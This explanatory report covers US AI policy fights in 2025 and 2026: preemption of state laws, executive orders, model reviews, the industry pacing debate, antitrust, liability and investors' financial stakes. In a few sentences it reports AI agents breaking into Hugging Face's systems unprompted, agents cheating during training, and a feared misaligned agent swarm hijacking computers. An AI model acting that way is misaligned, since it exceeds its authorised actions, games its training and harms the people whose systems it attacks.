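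Other recommendations in "America's AI Action Plan" are hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is imaginary. The plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that even experts often can't explain why a model produced a given output. It recommends that the military research agency DARPA lead a program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), controlling AI systems, and making them harder to manipulate. It also calls for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test the most capable models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. To make engineered pathogens harder to produce, it proposes that any institution with federal research funding should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

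The biosecurity measures are consistent with Andreessen's views, because he accepts that bad people may do bad things with AI. The passage on interpretability is much less consistent with them. If a system's builders cannot explain its behavior, Andreessen's assurance that people control it needs more support than he gives. The plan draws no conclusion about extinction, however. Its stated concern is that unpredictable models would be hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

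The plan was not only the work of investors, which may partly explain the mixture. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined the White House science office that spring, drafted much of it. He had opposed California's SB 1047, but in 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had called in an article for AI companies to disclose more about their most advanced systems.

None of these recommendations required a company to test or withhold a model, so a developer could have ignored the safety passages without breaking any law.

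### Three attempts to override state laws

House Republicans made the first attempt to block state AI laws in May 2025, when they added a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them to Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill passed the House by a single vote. The ban would have stopped California from enforcing a law like SB 1047 or SB 53. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold back American companies in the race with China.

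Andreessen and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported the ban. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the ban in *The New York Times*, calling a ten-year ban "far too blunt". In the campaign to remove rules, Andreessen was therefore on the same side as one of the large laboratories he warns about in his capture argument.

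The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to delete the ban. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted to delete the ban after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, failed. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate, and many Republican governors objected to losing the power to make their own laws. Few of the ban's opponents in Congress based their case on existential risk, so the vote is weak evidence of how seriously senators took that risk.

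Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, and failed again. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also reported that the administration planned to use federal funding to pressure states. However, a president cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule in January.

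This order also put Sacks's role in writing. Trump instructed officials to consult him on which state laws to single out, and told him and Kratsios to draft a proposal for Congress to override those laws. The order's stated reasons were that fifty sets of rules would be especially hard on startups, that the United States was in a race with its adversaries, and that a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms might force AI models to give false answers. A draft that leaked in November had also criticized SB 53 for resting on a "purely speculative" suspicion of catastrophic risk, but the signed version left that out and so no longer contained an explicit dismissal of the danger.

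The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That suit does not affect safety rules for the most capable models.

### Proposals in Congress in 2026

In March 2026, shortly before Sacks left, the White House recommended that Congress replace state AI laws it considered burdensome with a national standard, except on matters such as protecting children. It opposed creating a new federal agency for AI.

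Members of both parties have since moved partway toward that position. A discussion draft from around the start of June would set up a federal system for governing AI and override certain state laws, but only temporarily, according to Pillsbury. House members from both parties also introduced the FRONTIER Act. Congress had passed neither by the end of August.

The companies disagree about what should replace the state laws, and Yicai describes four positions. OpenAI wants one national safety standard, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggests getting large states to pass similar laws first so that Congress can adopt the result. Anthropic wants compulsory testing and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. It would keep the state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. Google favors an independent, industry-backed body,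 under federal oversight, to check voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open models.

### The response to Claude Mythos

Shortly before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models anyway.

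Officials also began to restrict AI themselves. The White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to its Mythos model, citing national security. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Mythos but did not receive the same scrutiny.

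On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. The next day Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said companies might have to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Sacks had mocked almost the same idea as a "DMV for AI". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded publicly that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

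The order that officials then drafted was much milder than Hassett's comparison had suggested. Developers could choose to give the government up to 90 days of access to their most powerful models before releasing them, and the draft ruled out compulsory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft. Trump invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on May 21.

### The call that stopped an order

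Sacks no longer worked at the White House, but he had attended briefings on the draft and reportedly said he would not oppose it. The night before the ceremony, he began to worry that a later administration could turn the voluntary reviews into compulsory ones. On Thursday morning he called Trump and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The call surprised White House staff, according to the reports that Pigman (2026) summarizes in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

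Trump called off the signing hours before it was due. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

*The Washington Post* reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump to argue against the order. Musk said this was false and that he still didn't know what was in the order, while Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places all three men's conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor adds that industry figures appealed to accelerationists on Vance's staff and at Hassett's National Economic Council.

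These accounts depend heavily on unnamed sources, but several outlets reported Sacks's call, and Trump changed course within hours, giving the reason Sacks had pressed on him. This is the clearest case of an investor altering a federal decision on AI, though Trump may already have been receptive. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

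Sacks called concerns about models as powerful as Mythos legitimate and said that the country needed defenses. But he argued on his podcast that month that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. He accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build "a permanent new infrastructure in Washington".

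He was right that the companies had held back, but they had done so voluntarily, and a government that relies on voluntary restraint has no protection if a company decides otherwise. On June 9, less than three weeks after the cancelled ceremony, Anthropic announced the public release of Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and under Sacks's approach the company alone would have judged whether those safeguards were good enough.

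Many of Trump's supporters wanted more oversight. That week Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other supporters had urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Kahn reports that 79% of Republican voters favored government safety tests in a poll by the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns on existential risk, so it had an interest in that result, but other polls also found majorities of Republicans worried about AI's effects on jobs and children.

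### The order Trump did sign

Twelve days after cancelling the ceremony, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, he boasted of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers but accepted that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations".

Under the order, officials must design a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Officials must also set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, with help from companies that volunteer. Like the May draft, these provisions do not authorize compulsory licensing.

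BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The government's access period fell from 90 days to 30, and the secretary of commerce gained a consulting role. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). He may not deserve all the credit, since some companies had lobbied to cut it to 14 days. The draft's opponents won a weaker review system but did not prevent the government from creating one.

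The order addresses people who use AI as a weapon, a danger that Andreessen and Sacks both accept. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI agents to break into computers. It does not address agents that break in without anyone asking them to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face six weeks later.

### Control without a licensing law

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone in response (Fortune (2026)). The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to DW. The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners it had vetted.

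Sacks had feared that voluntary review would become compulsory. In a sense the Commerce Department had already made it so, using export rules that predated Trump's order rather than the route Sacks described. Stopping the order would not have prevented this. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the arrangement was a kind of soft compliance system and that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security.

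Companies might well have preferred a law. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it used to evaluate models and questioning the basis for the controls on Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticizes the administration for contradictory impulses on regulation and "susceptibility to outside interests". Published rules would make it easier to tell whether officials were responding to a danger or to private lobbying.

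It was also unclear how well the government could evaluate AI models. Chris Fall resigned in July after three months as head of CAISI, without a public explanation (Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary system by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, they went through it with more than ten companies. The White House decided not to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), so most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings.

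According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, developers would limit their employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework exempts open models and does not restrict them after release.

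a16z had long wanted lighter rules for open models, and so had Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives sit on the president's council. The exemption matches their views, but none of the reports identifies who secured it. The administration had its own reason to favor open models, which it had promoted since the Action Plan as a way to spread American technology. The exemption is nevertheless a large gap in a system meant to limit dangerous hacking ability, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

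The timing of the reviews leaves another gap. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions of their models as close to public release as possible, rather than early ones. An unreleased research model that OpenAI was still testing was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

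## The dispute over slowing AI in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down. David Sacks told them to do so without government help, and Donald Trump called the danger a hoax.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's plan

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts on X. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He was optimistic that American laboratories could agree on pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI improves. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on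 making models more capable.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger's agreement makes Coxon's short time at Anthropic less of a reason to doubt him. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of the thread and quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

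Four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers. The warning is unusually specific, and by September 2027 people will be able to judge whether AI has become that capable.

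His plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, get lasting, employee-like access to each company. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

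Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step doesn't slow anything down, but without it nobody could tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He didn't say by how much, so readers can't tell from his essay whether the delay would save more lives than would be lost by waiting.

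### Who supported it

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend that pacing would be "well worth this cost", and said international coordination would need the government's help (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). Elon Musk also responded favorably. Within days, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the company had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and with Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis.

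Some of the plan's critics wanted more regulation than Amodei did. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish banks that ignore them. This objection is strong against Anthropic's voluntary commitment but weaker against the full plan, since Amodei also asked governments to make evaluators compulsory for other leading companies.

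### Sacks's reply

Sacks told the companies that they were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and also opposed any government approval process that would replace product liability. In his view, the threat of lawsuits and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

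He was right that any company may slow down on its own. Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview. But slowing down is what economists call a collective-action problem, because a company that does it alone may lose a great deal, even if every company would gain by doing it together.

Suppose four laboratories are each worth $1 trillion, and each adds one percentage point to this year's chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all four. A laboratory that slows down alone removes its percentage point but loses customers to faster rivals. If all four slow down, customers have no faster rival to switch to, and each laboratory's only loss comes from delaying some sales.

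| | Cost to each laboratory that slows | Reduction in its expected loss from catastrophe | Net result for its owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slows alone | $100 billion | 1% of $1 trillion = $10 billion | −$90 billion |
| All four slow | $20 billion | 4% of $1 trillion = $40 billion | +$20 billion |

The table's figures are invented. A company with a comfortable lead might lose few customers by slowing down, so Sacks's advice is more reasonable for the leader than for a company in third place. The table also omits the value that executives might place on their own lives. But it understates the problem too, because each company could win customers by secretly speeding up again once the other three have slowed. An agreement therefore needs someone who can check on the companies.

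### What antitrust law forbids

Sacks told the companies to "agree", but an agreement could get them into legal trouble. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and they settled by promising not to do so.

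The AI companies would be slowing down for the sake of safety, but that may not be a defense under antitrust law. An engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978, holding that people who think competition is harmful in their industry should take the argument to Congress.

On September 18, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a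 narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and cite Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver as evidence of intent.

The plaintiffs may well lose, because they have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that they said similar things. But the lawsuit makes it hard to argue that the companies were only pretending to have a legal problem. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Sharing safety research is probably fine, but agreeing on a limit to how fast products improve is much riskier.

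Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, shared Sacks's suspicion, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. A broad exemption could let the companies fix prices or shut out rivals. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, though Amodei's essay asked for a narrow one.

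Congress could slow every company without letting them negotiate in private by setting the limit itself. This would meet the objection about cartels, but Sacks also opposes government approval. His objections leave the companies to choose between slowing down alone, at a large cost, and slowing down together, at the risk of being sued.

### Whether lawsuits can deter a catastrophe

Product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its defective products cause, has advantages over licensing. No official has to predict which model will be dangerous, a startup doesn't have to wait for permission, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

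This reason weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay much more than it is worth. If a company worth about $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the most the company can expect to pay is about 1% of its value, or $10 billion. Its owners therefore have a financial reason to spend only up to $10 billion on preventing a disaster, when spending up to $100 billion would be worthwhile. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to sue.

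As a remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts should add punitive damages for the larger catastrophe the company risked. If a court valued each life at $10 million, even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.3 billion people would cost the company $83 billion. However, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm, and judges would have to estimate a probability that experts can't agree on. A system like Weil's would need new legislation, so it is not the discipline that Sacks says already exists.

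The attack on Hugging Face is also awkward for him because product liability is mainly about products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI had not sold the model behind most of the attack to anyone. Hugging Face might still be able to sue OpenAI for negligence.

Constantin points out that Europe is also extending product liability to AI. From December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product, and injured people will not have to prove that its maker was careless. But the EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The United States likewise requires nuclear operators both to carry liability insurance and to get a license. Product liability in America is mostly state law, so anyone who relies on it has to make sure that federal preemption of state AI laws, which Sacks has promoted, leaves it intact.

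### "The whole thing is a hoax"

Trump went much further than Sacks. On September 14 he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Stan (2026) writes in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

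The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a conference run by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. Huang put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience, and he called data centers the oil of the next 20 to 25 years (Kobie (2026), in *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested the week before that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI.

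Trump gave no evidence about what AI systems can do, but he raised a good question by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules really would ruin the companies, their leaders' support for them is a sign of sincerity. The idea that they would ruin the companies also conflicts with his own administration's charge that the companies are "moat-digging", or seeking protection from competitors, because the same rule can hardly both ruin an industry and entrench its leaders.

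### A "morally binding" accord

Two weeks later Trump invited the companies to the White House. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord also vaguely mentions possible future laws. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

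Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Because nobody can enforce the companies' promises, the accord doesn't solve the collective-action problem or answer Karpf's point about punishment. That same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

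On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). His choice of an intelligence chief suggests that he saw AI as a security matter, but not necessarily that he had begun to worry about losing control of it.

### Money in the midterm elections

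By then, investors and AI companies had been preparing for the November midterms for more than a year. Their largest campaign group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and others. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $125 million. It wanted a single national AI standard in place of state laws. Meta separately committed $65 million to its own groups, mainly for state elections.

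Public First, the main network on the other side, supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded it. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026, so AI industry money funded both sides, though the groups opposed to state regulation started with far more of it. Andreessen and Horowitz, who say they want to protect startups from the largest companies, were funding the same group as the president of OpenAI, so the donors didn't divide into Little Tech and Big Tech.

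Much of the advertising was not about AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. An affiliated group attacked him for having worked at Palantir, citing its contracts with immigration enforcement, although one of Leading the Future's donors had co-founded the company. Strategists presumably chose this subject because they thought it would move more votes than AI safety.

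Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It cautioned that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In a Democratic landslide, a group that backed more Democrats would look successful whatever voters thought about AI. The results show that the industry's spending did not get it the outcome it wanted, but they are weak evidence that voters fear extinction.

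Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, but Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. His position had softened by then, at least in tone. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary, like the accord. But saying that AI's bad elements need managing is inconsistent with calling all the warnings a hoax.

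### Critics from both camps

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed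 within a week, including some accelerationists, the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on existential risk, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts it.

Such different people could agree because the statement is about Anthropic's conduct. A safety researcher may sign because they think the danger is real and Anthropic is adding to it, while an accelerationist may sign because the company's warnings look insincere. We therefore can't infer from the number of signatures how many signatories think AI could kill everyone. Hypocrisy also wouldn't make Anthropic's warnings false. The company dropped its promise to pause alone and then asked everyone to slow down together, as we would expect given the collective-action problem, although a company that simply wanted to keep its lead might do the same.

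### How to measure a limit

Altman and Brockman made their own proposal on November 30, suggesting that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). This was a notable step for Brockman, who had been among the largest donors to Leading the Future.

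Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose the model reads a passage word by word and assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the words that actually come next. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as picking at random among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Laboratories already calculate perplexity, and it tends to fall smoothly as models grow, so it would be a convenient measure for setting a limit.

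Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but doubted that the measure would work. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A laboratory could, for instance, train a model to predict the test passages badly without making it worse at hacking. Predicting words is also very different from general ability, since language models were already better than people at guessing the next word in 2022, when they matched people at very little else.

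Kaplan also objected that the limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of text. OpenAI's agents learned to cheat in that kind of training, so a limit on perplexity alone could make AI more dangerous.

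## Financial stakes and how far they discount the claims

Almost everyone in the autumn dispute had a financial stake in AI, including the people who warned about it. Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, Huang ran Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Andreessen and Sacks invest in AI startups. Their stakes don't make them wrong, but how much to discount their claims depends on what they own and whether the claims can be checked independently.

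### What a16z and Nvidia stand to gain

a16z manages more than $90 billion, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology site. It has backed large AI developers such as OpenAI, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence, and many smaller companies that build products on other developers' models. Stanciuc (2026), in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*, reports that its new Machine Age Fund will buy into chips, memory, data centers and robotics. Horowitz and Casado are among the partners named on the announcement, but the firm didn't disclose whose money it had raised, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Raised a $1.1 Billion Machine Age Fund for AI Hardware* (2026).

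Three days later the firm announced that its latest fund for more mature companies had reached $8.5 billion. In *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, George and Raghuram (2026) make AI central to their case for the fund, writing that there is "no upper bound on the demand to turn compute into business outcomes".

Venture fund managers usually receive a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund, plus about 20% of any profit. a16z doesn't publish its terms, but under the usual ones, the Machine Age Fund would pay its managers $22 million a year in fees, and another $440 million if it tripled in value.

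Managers share the gains but not the losses, which rewards gambling. If the fund were certain to grow by 50%, their share of the profit would be $110 million. If it instead had an even chance of tripling or losing everything, the fund's average result would be the same, but the managers' average share would double to $220 million. Long shots make much less sense when there is only one bet to make than when a firm can make a hundred.

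Nvidia depends on AI even more heavily. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, $51.2 billion of its $57 billion in revenue, or 90%, came from data centers, which buy its chips mostly for AI. Huang then owned about 3.5% of the company, a stake worth well over $100 billion.

### Sacks and his waivers

We know more about Sacks's holdings because he worked for the government. Federal law forbids officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances unless the government waives the rule. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reports that the White House gave Sacks a waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI in June. He sold his stake in xAI and started selling his interests in about 90 venture funds. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, also sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his. Axios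 (2025) adds that he was getting rid of his holdings in Meta.

White House lawyers concluded that Sacks's remaining investments were "not so substantial" that they were likely to affect his work. In the crypto waiver, they put his investments in private crypto companies at under 3.8% of his investment assets, as Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). They gave no dollar figure, but *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) cites an estimate that Sacks is worth $2 billion, and 3.8% of that would be $76 million. Kathleen Clark, a law professor specializing in government ethics, told Loizos that 3.8% might be a small sum for a law professor but was "a heck of a lot of money" for Sacks. She also objected that the lawyers had ignored how much the investments might grow, since venture capitalists invest for growth.

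The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (November 2025) found that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. His filings labeled only 11 of those 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 had "AI" in their names.

Both ways of counting can mislead. By 2025 nearly every software company advertised some AI feature, so many of the 449 probably don't depend on federal AI policy. But the White House lawyers expected many of the software companies to eventually use AI in their main business. The number of companies is also a poor measure of how much money is involved, since one stake in a successful defense startup could be worth more than a hundred stakes in struggling ones, and Sacks's public filings don't give the values.

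Sacks called the investigation a "nothing burger" (SFist, 2025) and hired a law firm to write to the newspaper. His spokeswoman said the conflict-of-interest story was false and that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which kinds of AI investment he should sell. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) quotes him saying on his podcast that selling promising investments had "cost me a lot of money". He probably did give up a good deal, since xAI's value rose steeply after he sold, and he could have stayed in California if he had only wanted to get richer. But he still has a financial interest in the investments he kept.

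Shontell defends the arrangement because she would rather have an experienced AI investor shape policy than a senator who had to ask Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. She also quotes a billionaire supporter's motto, "No conflict, no interest." This is a reasonable argument for asking Sacks how the industry works, but a weaker one for relying on him to judge whether to restrain it, because other people also understand the technology. Steve Bannon told NPR that Sacks's judgment bothered him more than the conflicts did.

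Sacks's formal role shrank in March 2026, but his allies kept up the campaign. Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that two of the three directors of a political group that promotes AI and opposes "red tape" are senior executives at Craft, Sacks's venture capital firm. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a campaign group, counts 12 of the 13 members of the science council Sacks helps lead as executives or investors with significant interests in AI.

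### Which policies would help or hurt them

| | Would probably raise the value of its AI interests | Would probably lower it |
|---|---|---|
| a16z | Federal preemption, exemptions for open models, faster permits for data centers | Liability for open models, a long pause in training |
| Sacks and Craft | Federal preemption, more government purchases of AI and drones | State rules on AI products, higher prices for using models |
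| Nvidia | More data centers, freer chip exports | Limits on computing power, tighter export controls |
| Anthropic, for comparison | Safety rules that slower rivals must also meet, tighter chip controls on China | Limits on its own training or sales |

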